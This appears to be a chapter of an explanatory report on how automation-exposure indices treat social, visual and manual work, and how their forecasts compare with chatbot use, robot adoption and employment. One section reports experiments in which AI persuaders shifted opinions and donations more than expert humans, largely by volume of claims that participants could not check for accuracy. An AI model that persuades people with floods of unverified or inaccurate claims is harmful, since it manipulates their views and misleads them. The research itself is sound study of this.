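Automation indices leave out touch, but many count contact with other people, usually as a reason to expect a job to last. Frey and Osborne used four social ratings this way in 2013. Economists published more elaborate versions after chatbots had begun to hold fluent conversations.

Contact with people involves several kinds of work. A nurse who calms a frightened patient before a blood draw notices the fear, finds something helpful to say, persuades the patient to go ahead, and stays in the room as the person responsible for what happens. Machines have progressed much further on some of these four things than on others, and most indices combine them.

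### The IMF's discount for contact with people

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) started from the Felten index and lowered each occupation's score if AI seemed more likely to support its workers than to replace them. Their measure of this likelihood, potential complementarity (θ), combines 11 of O\*NET's 57 work contexts (ratings of a job's physical and social conditions) with the job zone, a five-step grouping by education and training.

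| Component | O\*NET items | Weight of each item in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact; public speaking | 1/12 |
| Responsibility | For outcomes; for other people's health | 1/12 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work; physical proximity to others | 1/12 |
| Criticality | Consequence of errors; freedom of decisions; frequency of decisions | 1/18 |
| Routine | Low degree of automation; unstructured work | 1/12 |
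| Skills | Job zone | 1/6 |

The weights follow from averaging the items within each component and then averaging the six components. Pizzinelli and colleagues divide the result by 100 and adjust the Felten score, AIOE, as follows:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ of any occupation, 0.31, so they get no discount. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest, 0.78, so their score falls by 47 percent. The median occupation has a θ of 0.58, and its score falls by 27 percent.

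Contact with people has a modest effect on this discount. Raising an occupation's rating for face-to-face contact from 50 to 100 would raise θ by 0.04, and the rating's entire range can add only 0.08. Moving from job zone 2 to job zone 5 adds 0.10. A lawyer's score therefore gets more protection from long training than a care aide's score gets from constant contact with clients.

Pizzinelli and colleagues give two reasons for including face-to-face contact. They write that a doctor explaining a diagnosis relies on understanding and empathy that AI can't fully replicate, and that social norms may keep such conversations for people. Better models would weaken only the first reason. They concede that the discount may lose its relevance as AI becomes more precise and people trust it more, and they include an exercise in which the weight on complementarity can change.

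### Human capabilities as a score

Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), at MIT Sloan, started from human capabilities and asked which ones make up for AI's shortcomings. Their EPOCH index has five groups: empathy and emotional intelligence; presence, networking and connectedness; opinion, judgment and ethics; creativity and imagination; and hope, vision and leadership. According to the school's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings*, they sorted nearly 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 750 clusters. Each cluster has separate scores for risk of automation, potential for augmentation and reliance on EPOCH capabilities.

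The index divides interpersonal work more finely than O\*NET, which has a single rating for social perceptiveness. *The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, slides, May 2026) lists trust, physical presence and non-verbal cues under presence, separately from empathy. A telephone counsellor and a ward nurse could therefore score differently on presence but the same on empathy.

Loaiza and Rigobon found that occupations with more of any EPOCH capability tended to gain employment between 2016 and 2024. The link was strongest for hope and next strongest for opinion, ahead of the capabilities closest to reading people. Loaiza points out that many senior managers do high-scoring work, and growth in management could have many causes. Most of the period was also before ChatGPT's release. The regressions can't show that human capabilities protected anyone from AI, and Loaiza and Rigobon describe them as non-causal.

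EPOCH also assumes a human advantage that a test would have to establish. According to MIT Sloan, AI may detect emotions, but only people can share an experience and form a meaningful connection. If that is true by definition, no improvement in how machines converse could lower the empathy score.

The OECD used a more testable method, in which experts rated AI on nine five-level scales, including one for social interaction. It tentatively places some of what teachers do at the top level of that scale. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's levels with those each occupation needs and calculates a gap, which is larger when AI is further from being able to do the work. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, the gap is 6.4 for community and social service jobs, 5.8 for legal and education jobs, and 2.6 for sales.

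The OECD's ranking nearly reverses the Felten index's result for counsellors and social workers. Their job family scores well above average on the language-modelling version of the Felten index, which has no measure of social perceptiveness, while the OECD has a separate scale for social interaction. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, but settling it would require tests of how machines perform with people.

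### Recognizing how someone feels

Language models do well on written tests of emotional understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in the tests' original validation studies. All six models are now much less capable than the best available.

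These tests describe a situation in words and ask what a person in it probably feels, or which response would work best. The writer of the question has already picked out the relevant cues, as in the written scenarios that the Claude models handled well. A question about a blood draw might state that the patient has gone pale and stopped talking, but a nurse has to notice this while looking for a vein.

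Good evidence on how well machines read live faces and voices is harder to get, partly because the right answer is uncertain. People don't show each feeling with one fixed expression. An angry customer may smile, and a frightened patient may sit very still. Researchers have often tested emotion-recognition software on recordings of actors, who make feelings easier to see than most patients do, so a high score is weak evidence that the software would work on a hospital ward.

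Nurses probably miss some quiet fear too, so they are not a perfect standard. A useful comparison would give nurses and models the same encounter as a transcript, as sound and as video, then check their guesses against what the patient reported feeling. The 81 percent figure corresponds only to the transcript version, and that transcript was unusually helpful because it mentioned the pallor.

### Finding the right words

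Machines have also done well at wording sympathetic replies. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports preliminary research in which people rated AI-generated responses as more compassionate than human ones. Longer responses got higher ratings, and the article suggests that tired doctors and nurses may not manage long, thorough answers. It assigns final decisions and all non-verbal communication to people.

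The length and speed of an AI's messages seem to account for part of the sympathy that people perceive in it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made some AI systems write messages as short as a person's, and as slowly. People who talked with these systems felt less understood, by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6.4 points, but found the AI more human-like, by 7.5 points.

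Participants in those experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. That allows a fair comparison of wording, but patients may react differently if a clinic tells them they are talking to a machine. *Insights in emotion science*, a journal editorial, summarizes an article by Tagesson and Stenseke on people's negative view of empathy when they realize AI produced it. Tagesson and Stenseke think attitudes could change until people regard some AI empathy as real. If so, a low rating after disclosure would measure how willing people are to accept comfort from a machine, which could change even if the words stayed the same.

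### Out-arguing debate champions

The evidence against the assumed bottleneck is clearest for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat on a neutral topic.

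| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. The debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. No human persuader's estimated effect reached the AI average.

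The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

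This result is a problem for the view that persuasion is a form of reading people. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more arguments than a person can type, with no sign that it understood its partners better. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Speed doesn't fully explain the AI's performance, though, since it matched coached champions even when slowed down.

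In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

Between five and ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. Fading effects matter much more to a social worker trying to change a client's habits than to a fundraiser who needs one decision today.

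The experiments also tested only text conversations between strangers. Canvassers can usually see or hear hesitation, and they could not use that skill in a typed chat. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and no gain from adding skilled listening to video conversations. This is evidence against people having a large advantage that the text format hid. A doctor talking to a longtime patient is a different case, because the trust existed before the conversation.

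These results affect Frey and Osborne's four social variables differently. Persuasion is no longer an obstacle to automation in written exchanges, so an index that lowers an online fundraiser's score because the job requires persuasion is out of date. The tests give no similar reason to stop counting assisting and caring for others as an obstacle, since that usually requires physical work as well as talking. Social perceptiveness falls between the two, because models can interpret a described feeling far better than they have been shown to notice one. The experiments did not test negotiation, which differs from them because the other side also wants something.

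### Why clients may still want a person

The strongest defence of a social score is that its forecast may be correct although machines have acquired much of the skill. Even if a chatbot could reassure a patient as well as a nurse does, someone would still have to hold the arm steady and insert the needle, and that person could reassure the patient in almost no extra time. Similarly, an aide talks with a client while washing and dressing them, so software that took over the conversation would save the employer little time until a robot could also do the washing.

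A job may also keep a human worker because someone has to be responsible for the results. A nurse can lose a licence, a clinic can be sued, and a patient can demand an explanation from either. Pizzinelli and colleagues expect people to keep overseeing AI where errors have grave consequences. But human supervision doesn't guarantee accountability. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* describes research in which people working alongside AI shifted moral blame onto it. Keeping a nurse gives the patient someone responsible only if the nurse can overrule the machine and expects to answer for the result.

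Some people don't want a machine in certain roles. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, who asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. Participants judged each one twice, first with AI as it was and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations for which they supported automation rose from 30 to 58 percent. Clergy, childcare workers and therapists were among the occupations where people refused AI however well it performed.

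The remaining 42 percent of occupations include about 12 percent that drew strong moral objections, according to Allwork.Space's *Americans support AI taking 30% of jobs according to new study* (2026). That leaves about 30 percent where people resisted for weaker or mixed reasons. Support for AI as an aid to workers was much broader, at 94 percent.

Friis and Riley also measured moral objection on a scale from 1 to 7. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs* gives scores of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers and 2.31 for search marketing strategists. The survey produced 23,570 occupation ratings, according to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), or about 25 per occupation. If answers about one occupation had a standard deviation of 1.75 (an invented figure), their average would have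 a standard error of 0.35. Clergy and childcare workers would be statistically indistinguishable, but both would be far above the marketers.

People's opinions about automating an occupation can differ from their choices as clients. Someone may object to AI therapists in general and still use a free chatbot at night, or approve of automated cashiers and still queue for a human one. Stated objections are good evidence of what voters and regulators might resist, but weaker evidence of what customers will pay for.

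### Inability and refusal in one number

Only some of these measures separate jobs that AI cannot do from jobs that people won't let it do. The IMF's θ does not, because it uses the same work contexts to represent both, and neither does EPOCH, because it groups trust with physical presence and non-verbal cues.

Dominski and colleagues had language models rate time savings and unaided completion twice, once for the technology by itself and once allowing for economic, regulatory and organizational constraints, but their score uses only the more cautious answer. If AI could save 80 percent of the time on a step in principle but 30 percent under the rules, the step counts as 30, the same as a step on which AI is capable of saving only 30 percent. Their separate rating for human advantage also mixes technical limits with other constraints, since a "yes" may mean that nobody has built a robot to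 lift the patient or that the law requires a nurse.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* scores only capability, not adoption, regulation or social choice. This makes the gap between AI capabilities and job requirements easier to interpret, but a small gap can't show whether customers would accept the machine.

Willingness also depends on whom researchers ask. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked workers which of 844 tasks they would like AI to take over. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 percent of use of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. A nurse might gladly hand over paperwork, and a patient might not care, but both would object to a machine delivering bad news.

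Friis and Riley come closest to separating the public's moral objections to AI from the limits on what it can do. They found "moral friction zones", such as school psychology, where AI is capable but unwelcome, and "latent zones", such as cashiers' work, where people accept AI but the technology lags behind. An index with a single social rating would tend to score school psychologists as being at low risk of automation without showing that public attitudes are what protect them.

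Public refusal to replace psychologists with AI protects the role more than it protects each psychologist's job, because the same public mostly accepts AI as an aid. If AI took over enough of the notes and letters for each psychologist to see 20 percent more pupils, a school district with the same number of pupils to see would need about a sixth fewer psychologists (1 − 1/1.2), even though no pupil would talk to a machine.

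## Where AI and robots are used, and at what cost

Employers or workers have to adopt a machine before it can take over work, so adoption is the earliest outcome an exposure score could predict. The best records are of chatbot use, because the companies that run chatbots can analyse millions of conversations. Cameras that inspect products and robots that move boxes leave no comparable record, so researchers have to estimate their use from costs or count the machines.

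### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic's first Economic Index (February 2025) used about a million conversations with its chatbot Claude. A program called Clio matched each conversation with the O*NET task that best described Claude's part in it, without showing the text to the researchers. Anthropic then added up the matches by occupation. Computer and mathematical jobs accounted for 37.2 percent of conversations but 3.4 percent of American workers. Transport accounted for 0.3 percent of conversations and 9.1 percent of workers. Use was also low in jobs at both ends of the pay scale that require manual skill, such as shampooer and obstetrician.

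Matching a Claude conversation to a job task does not show whether the user was doing that job. Anthropic could not tell whether someone who wanted editing advice was at work or writing a novel at home. Similarly, a patient's question about what happens in a blood test could match a phlebotomist's task of explaining the procedure, even though no phlebotomist used Claude.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. They had GPT-4o mark which of 332 work activities that O*NET shares across occupations matched each conversation, once for what the user wanted and once for what Copilot did. For example, someone repairing a pump has a physical goal, but Copilot's part is to explain the repair. The boundaries between activities are vague, and people who labelled the same conversations reached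 an agreement of only 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.40.

The score for occupation *i* adds up its activities *j*:

*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*c*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ × *w*ᵢⱼ)

An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of all activity in the conversations. *c* is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, *s* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and *w* is the activity's weight in the occupation. An activity with *c* = 0.8, *s* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1 would add 0.04 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues averaged a score for users' goals with one for Copilot's actions. In the second score, they removed the weight of physical tasks because software that produces text can't perform them. Low scores for handwork therefore come from this assumption as well as from the conversations.

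| Job group | Copilot score |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.38 |
| Counsellors and social workers | 0.25 |
| School teachers | 0.18 |
| Cooks and food preparation workers | 0.15 |
| Doctors, nurses and others who diagnose or treat | 0.13 |
| Construction trades | 0.07 |
| Other healthcare support, including phlebotomists | 0.06 |
| Textile and garment workers | 0.05 |
| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |

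Counsellors score about six times as high as home health aides, probably because talking and writing count for more than physical care, as they do in the Felten index. But some of the conversations behind the counsellors' score probably came from people without a counsellor who wanted advice. The cooks' score may also include questions about dinner at home, since anyone could use this version of Copilot.

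*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applied the method to Microsoft's workplace assistant, which should exclude most household questions. On average, users' goals involved 1.68 work activities per conversation, and the assistant's responses involved 3.26.

### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined records of Claude's use with the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues into a measure they called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if its rating is at least 0.5 and people used Claude for it at work often enough. A covered task gets full credit where Claude does the work by itself and half credit where it assists a person. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

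Suppose workers in some job spend 10 percent of their time on tasks that Claude does alone, 20 percent on tasks where it assists, and the rest on tasks it doesn't touch. The job's observed exposure is

0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.20

Programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent, followed by data entry workers at 67 percent. Claude covered 33 percent of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with the 94 percent rated as theoretically possible. Thirty percent of American workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers, had jobs with no coverage.

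Chat logs don't record manual work, so those zeros can confirm a low score only for software. Dishwashing jobs would still have zero observed exposure if every restaurant bought a robot to load the racks. The method also excludes any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as impossible to speed up, even if people do use Claude for it. Such tasks made up 3 percent of Claude's use. The other 97 percent was for tasks rated as feasible. This is good evidence that the ratings describe what chatbots can help with, but it doesn't show what robots can do.

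A task that software could do can also score zero. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agreed but found no one using Claude for the task. They suggest that legal limits, human checks and the need for particular software can slow adoption.

### Whose conversations they are

Chatbot use varies widely by occupation. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure this by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment. In their data, computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of employment and 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, a ratio of about 9.4. Food preparation occupations account for 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations, a ratio of about 0.08.

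Dividing an occupation's score by this ratio corrects for how many of its workers use the platform, but not for which tasks they use it for. If the few cooks who use Claude ask about menus, the corrected score still reflects menus rather than chopping. The correction still matters for policy. When Yin and Ogut allocated a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund by the platform's ranking of occupations, 39 percent of the money went to occupations that the workforce-weighted ranking did not identify as exposed.

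Usage records also change when the product changes. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that the share of conversations in which people collaborated with Claude rose from 47 to 52 percent between August and November 2025, while the share in which they handed work over fell from 49 to 45 percent. They suggest that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged collaboration. Since observed exposure gives collaboration half credit, a job's score could fall during such a shift even though the software had improved.

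### What workers report

Surveys avoid part of this problem by including people who never use a chatbot. Dominski and colleagues compared their scores with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks American workers whether they use generative AI at work. They pooled four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026 and kept the 141 occupations with at least 20 respondents. Adoption averaged 45 percent and ranged from 5 to 87 percent.

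| Exposure score | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | 0.57 |
| AI agents | 0.57 |
| Change from machine learning to agents | 0.71 |
| Change from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Felten and colleagues, language version | 0.70 |

How far older machine learning could do a job was therefore unrelated to whether its workers now use generative AI. The team rated this retrospectively, so the result doesn't directly test the 2018 rubric by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It does help explain why changes in scores predict use better than their levels. The agents score is the old score plus everything added since, and the old part is unrelated to chatbot use, so including it weakens the correlation.

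The Felten index matched chatbot use nearly as well as the newer scores did, with a much simpler method. Since that index mostly separates mental from manual jobs, much of the match may only reflect that people who read and write for a living use chatbots more.

Some manual workers use AI too. Dining room attendants and similar food workers had the smallest rise in exposure of any occupation, but 35 percent of them reported using generative AI at work, compared with 15 percent of construction helpers and 11 percent of housekeepers. If only 20 attendants answered, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 14 to 56 percent. Their answers also don't show which tasks they used it for. An attendant could use it to translate a message to a manager and still clear tables by hand.

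Ogut and Yin (2026) found a much weaker link in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*. They merged four language models' task ratings with the Felten index into one corrected score. They left out Webb's patent measure because it had almost nothing in common with the others. Across 333 occupations in the 2024 survey, the corrected score had a rank correlation of 0.28 with reported use and an ordinary correlation of 0.22.

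Small samples probably account for some of the difference. If the true adoption rates vary with variance *V* and the survey adds sampling variance *E*, the correlation that researchers observe is

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*V* / (*V* + *E*))

If true rates average 45 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their variance *V* is 0.04. With five respondents per occupation, the sampling variance *E* is 0.45 × 0.55 / 5, or about 0.05, and a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.47. With 20 respondents, it would appear as 0.61. Both figures are still above 0.28, and timing may explain more of the gap, because fewer workers had adopted generative AI in 2024. The share of American workers using it on the job rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026.

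Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) used face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Twelve percent used AI at work, ranging from 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth of jobs to nearly 25 percent in the most exposed fifth. Exposure was only part of the reason. Among similar people in the same country, adoption was 10.1 percentage points higher in jobs one standard deviation more exposed. The difference fell to 4.9 points once Henseke also held constant education, computer use, type of employer and industry. Among equally exposed workers, those with degrees and those with more say in workplace decisions were more likely to use AI.

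The interviewers asked about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", with ChatGPT as the first example. A warehouse worker who spends the day beside a robot could truthfully answer no. So could an inspector whose production line has a camera that rejects bad parts, if the inspector doesn't think of the camera as AI. Neither the survey nor the chat logs can therefore be used to test whether indices predict the spread of machine vision or robots.

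### What a camera has to save

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Beyond AI Exposure* where adopting machine vision would be profitable. They searched O*NET by hand and found 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as checking trays for missing items. They then compared the cost of a system as accurate as a competent worker with what employers pay people to do the task.

Their example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. The most the bakery could save in wages is

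5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

Svanberg and colleagues estimate that the engineering for a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, with later payments discounted at 5 percent, the total is about $2.87 million, or $631,000 a year. About 44 such bakeries would have to share the system for the wages saved to cover this cost, which excludes data and computing. A minimal project, at $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain, would still need 11 bakeries.

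Across the economy, 36 percent of jobs had at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8 percent had one that would be profitable for the employer to automate. Measured by wages, 23 percent of exposed vision work was worth automating, or 49 percent if every system cost as little as the minimal project. These estimates used 2022 wages and 2023 computing prices, and assumed that most firms would have to pay for a custom system. A baker still has to photograph the flour, but can now show the photograph to an ordinary chatbot instead of a custom system.

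Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, updated the method and allowed firms to automate part of a task. They measure the worker's job as removing uncertainty. If *H*(task) is the uncertainty before anyone looks, *H*(AI) what remains after the software has looked, and *H*(required) what an acceptable worker would leave, the share of labour that the software replaces is

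*r* = (*H*(task) − *H*(AI)) / (*H*(task) − *H*(required))

with a maximum of 1. Suppose a baggage screener has to sort items into four equally likely categories, so *H*(task) is ln 4, or 1.39. If an acceptable screener leaves 0.10 and the software leaves 0.40, *r* is 0.99 / 1.29, or 77 percent. Reducing the software's uncertainty from 0.40 to 0.10 costs far more than getting it down to 0.40, so the firm may prefer to keep a person for the doubtful bags.

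In this model, if each firm built its own system, automating 10.8 percent of exposed vision work, measured by pay, would be worthwhile, though most of that automation would be partial. This is lower than the earlier 23 percent, but the two figures come from different cost models, so the drop is not evidence that machine vision became less economical. If all the firms in an industry group used one system, the figure would be 96.7 percent, and with one system for the whole economy it would be 99.6 percent. Even then, machine vision would replace work that accounts for less than 4 percent of all American pay, because few jobs consist mainly of looking.

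Standardized visual tasks are the cheapest to automate. Li and colleagues estimate that if firms in an industry group shared vision systems, the systems could economically take over 24 percent of airport security screeners' time, and fully automate nearly all of that share. The visual tasks they counted include X-ray inspection and spotting suspicious bags, but not pat-down searches. Zoologists spend 13 percent of their time on visual tasks, and less than half of that is worth automating, because distinguishing more than 250 species takes a much more expensive model than distinguishing three kinds of bag.

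Li and colleagues also partly account for other senses by counting only the visual share of each task. A light truck driver inspecting the vehicle, for example, looks at fluid levels, listens to the engine and feels the tyres. GPT-4o estimated the visual shares, and five researchers checked them. The estimates depend on the quality of the task descriptions, but a task that needs touch does score lower than one that needs only sight.

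### Robots at work

Manufacturers and operators seldom count robots by the occupation whose work they do. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Makers of cars and electronics were the largest buyers. Most of these robots are the older, preprogrammed kind that Webb's patent score reflects.

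Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Most of them carry shelves or parcels, and Vulcan, the arm that picks goods by sight and touch, is much newer. The driverless taxi company Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, in a few American cities. Commercial towel-folding robots operate on a much smaller scale. DYNA's 200,000 towels in three months come to about 2,200 a day. At 150 towels an hour, two people could fold about that many in an eight-hour day.

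Setting up a robot costs about the same whether it handles a hundred items a day or ten thousand, so robots make more financial sense in warehouses and factories than in clinics, where a phlebotomist sees a few dozen patients a day. This fits Anthropic's estimate that robots cost less than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

Frey and Osborne correctly labeled driving as automatable in 2013, before any company ran a driverless taxi service. Their 0.99 probability of automation for hand sewers has held up less well, since garment factories still rely largely on people to guide the cloth. The MIT robot index also ranks hand sewers near the top, but slow adoption doesn't contradict it because it assumes more capable robots. Anthropic's index matches where robots are used, but its ratings were made after the robots arrived, so the match isn't a successful prediction.

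### Sight, touch and conversation

The indices' scores for visual work are mostly untested. The version of the Felten index that predicts chatbot use well covers only language. Lifeguards have zero observed exposure in usage data because nobody uses a chatbot to watch a swimming pool, but Li and colleagues estimate that vision systems could economically replace 14 percent of the time of lifeguards, ski patrollers and similar workers. Testing the scores properly would require records of which pools, airports and factories have installed such systems, and how much watching their staff still do.

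None of the indices has a rating for touch, so they made no separate prediction about it that adoption data could test. Robots have spread fastest where employers could arrange the work to require little touch, with uniform parts, standard shelves and roads. This pattern fits equally well with the idea that the need for touch slows automation and the idea that robots go wherever volume is high. Comparing equally busy workplaces that differ in how much their workers rely on touch would help separate the two explanations.

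Scores for interpersonal work have predicted AI use best where the work consists of talking and writing. As with the Felten scores, counsellors' high Copilot score doesn't show that the software read anyone's feelings. Worker surveys miss people who talk to a chatbot instead of booking a counsellor, because no counsellor would report having used AI. These conversations may appear in chat logs. Measuring this kind of adoption would take a survey of clients.

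## What happened to the jobs the indices flagged

Frey and Osborne published their probabilities in 2013, long enough ago to check whether the occupations they rated as automatable did worse than the others. They estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many would disappear, so growth in a high-risk occupation doesn't refute them. But if machines had an important effect on employment, high-probability occupations should have grown more slowly than low-probability ones.

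### Frey and Osborne's record

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, compared the automation probabilities with official employment counts for 701 US occupations in 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Occupations with a probability near 0 grew by an average of 13 percent over the five years, and those with a probability near 1 grew by about 6.4 percent. The difference of 6.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

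Most of that success came from office and sales work. When Coelli and Borland controlled for the older distinction between routine and nonroutine, mental and manual jobs, the difference shrank to 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9. Routine mental jobs, meaning office and sales work, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 percent of routine mental employment at high risk, so they were right about that group. They had also put 61 percent of routine manual employment at high risk, but those jobs, in production and in operating machines and vehicles, grew about as fast as professional work. American factories were still rehiring after the 2008 recession, which may have hidden some losses to machines.

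The probabilities in "The Future of Employment" predicted poorly for at least one large caring occupation. The paper rated personal care aides as at high risk of automation, but their employment rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

Coelli and Borland also tested the idea that skilled hands protect jobs. Frey and Osborne had argued for it, although their own automation probabilities were slightly higher for jobs that needed more dexterity. Coelli and Borland combined the ratings for finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions into one score and used it to divide employment into thirds. Jobs in the bottom third grew 6.3 points more slowly than jobs in the middle third, with a 95 percent range from roughly 0 to 12.6 points. The gap stayed about the same when they held constant how routine each job was, so the decline of clerical work probably doesn't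 explain all of it. But the top third grew no faster than the middle third, so dexterity beyond a moderate level brought no visible advantage.

### A wider gap in 21 countries

In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (OECD, 2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez ran a similar check using the OECD's own estimates of automation risk, which built on Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. They covered 38 occupational groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 percent in the safer half. Five of the six groups that shrank were in the riskier half.

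The averages count every occupational group equally, whatever its size. Some groups went against the pattern. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs rated highly automatable, yet their employment grew faster than that of any group except computing professionals. Workers in occupations at high risk of automation stayed in their jobs for less time than before. Adjusted for age, typical tenure fell by the equivalent of about one month over the seven years for every 10 points of extra risk.

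Education could explain much of the gap between 6 percent job growth in riskier occupations and 18 percent in safer ones. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of the highly educated. The share of working-age people with little education then fell by 4 percentage points. Employers recruiting from a better-educated population would have added graduate jobs even without new machines. Rising education also complicates Anthropic's 50-year comparison of jobs exposed to robots.

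Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, and neither did countries that added more robots. One possible reason, according to the OECD, is that automation can lower a product's price as well as the labour needed to make it, so customers buy more. The OECD also notes that countries with more jobs at risk tended to have faster productivity growth.

### Twenty-seven examples in the official counts

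In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined employment in 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Combined employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, while total employment grew by 6.6 percent. The table compares some of them with the bureau's projections from a decade earlier.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
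|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Surgeons, except eye surgeons | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Welders | −2.3% | −0.9% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | +5.7% | −0.3% |
| Janitors and cleaners | +4.4% | +1.2% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Labourers and movers of freight and stock | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +13.7% | +29.7% |

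Freight and stock movers are the best example of rising demand adding more jobs than automation removed. Their work is close to that of the warehouse packers who top Anthropic's robot index, and Amazon was installing robots in its warehouses during this decade, but their numbers still rose by more than 600,000. Handel's general explanation is that robots may reduce the staff each warehouse needs, while online shopping, made cheaper partly by those robots, increases the number of warehouses. If shoppers stop buying more, further automation will start to reduce employment.

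Surgeons lost the most jobs of any hands-on occupation on the list, but the decline began before 2009. Handel attributes it to something other than AI, and no machine in use could have performed surgery on its own. A forecaster looking only at the employment figures could have mistaken the decline for evidence that the robot indices were accurate.

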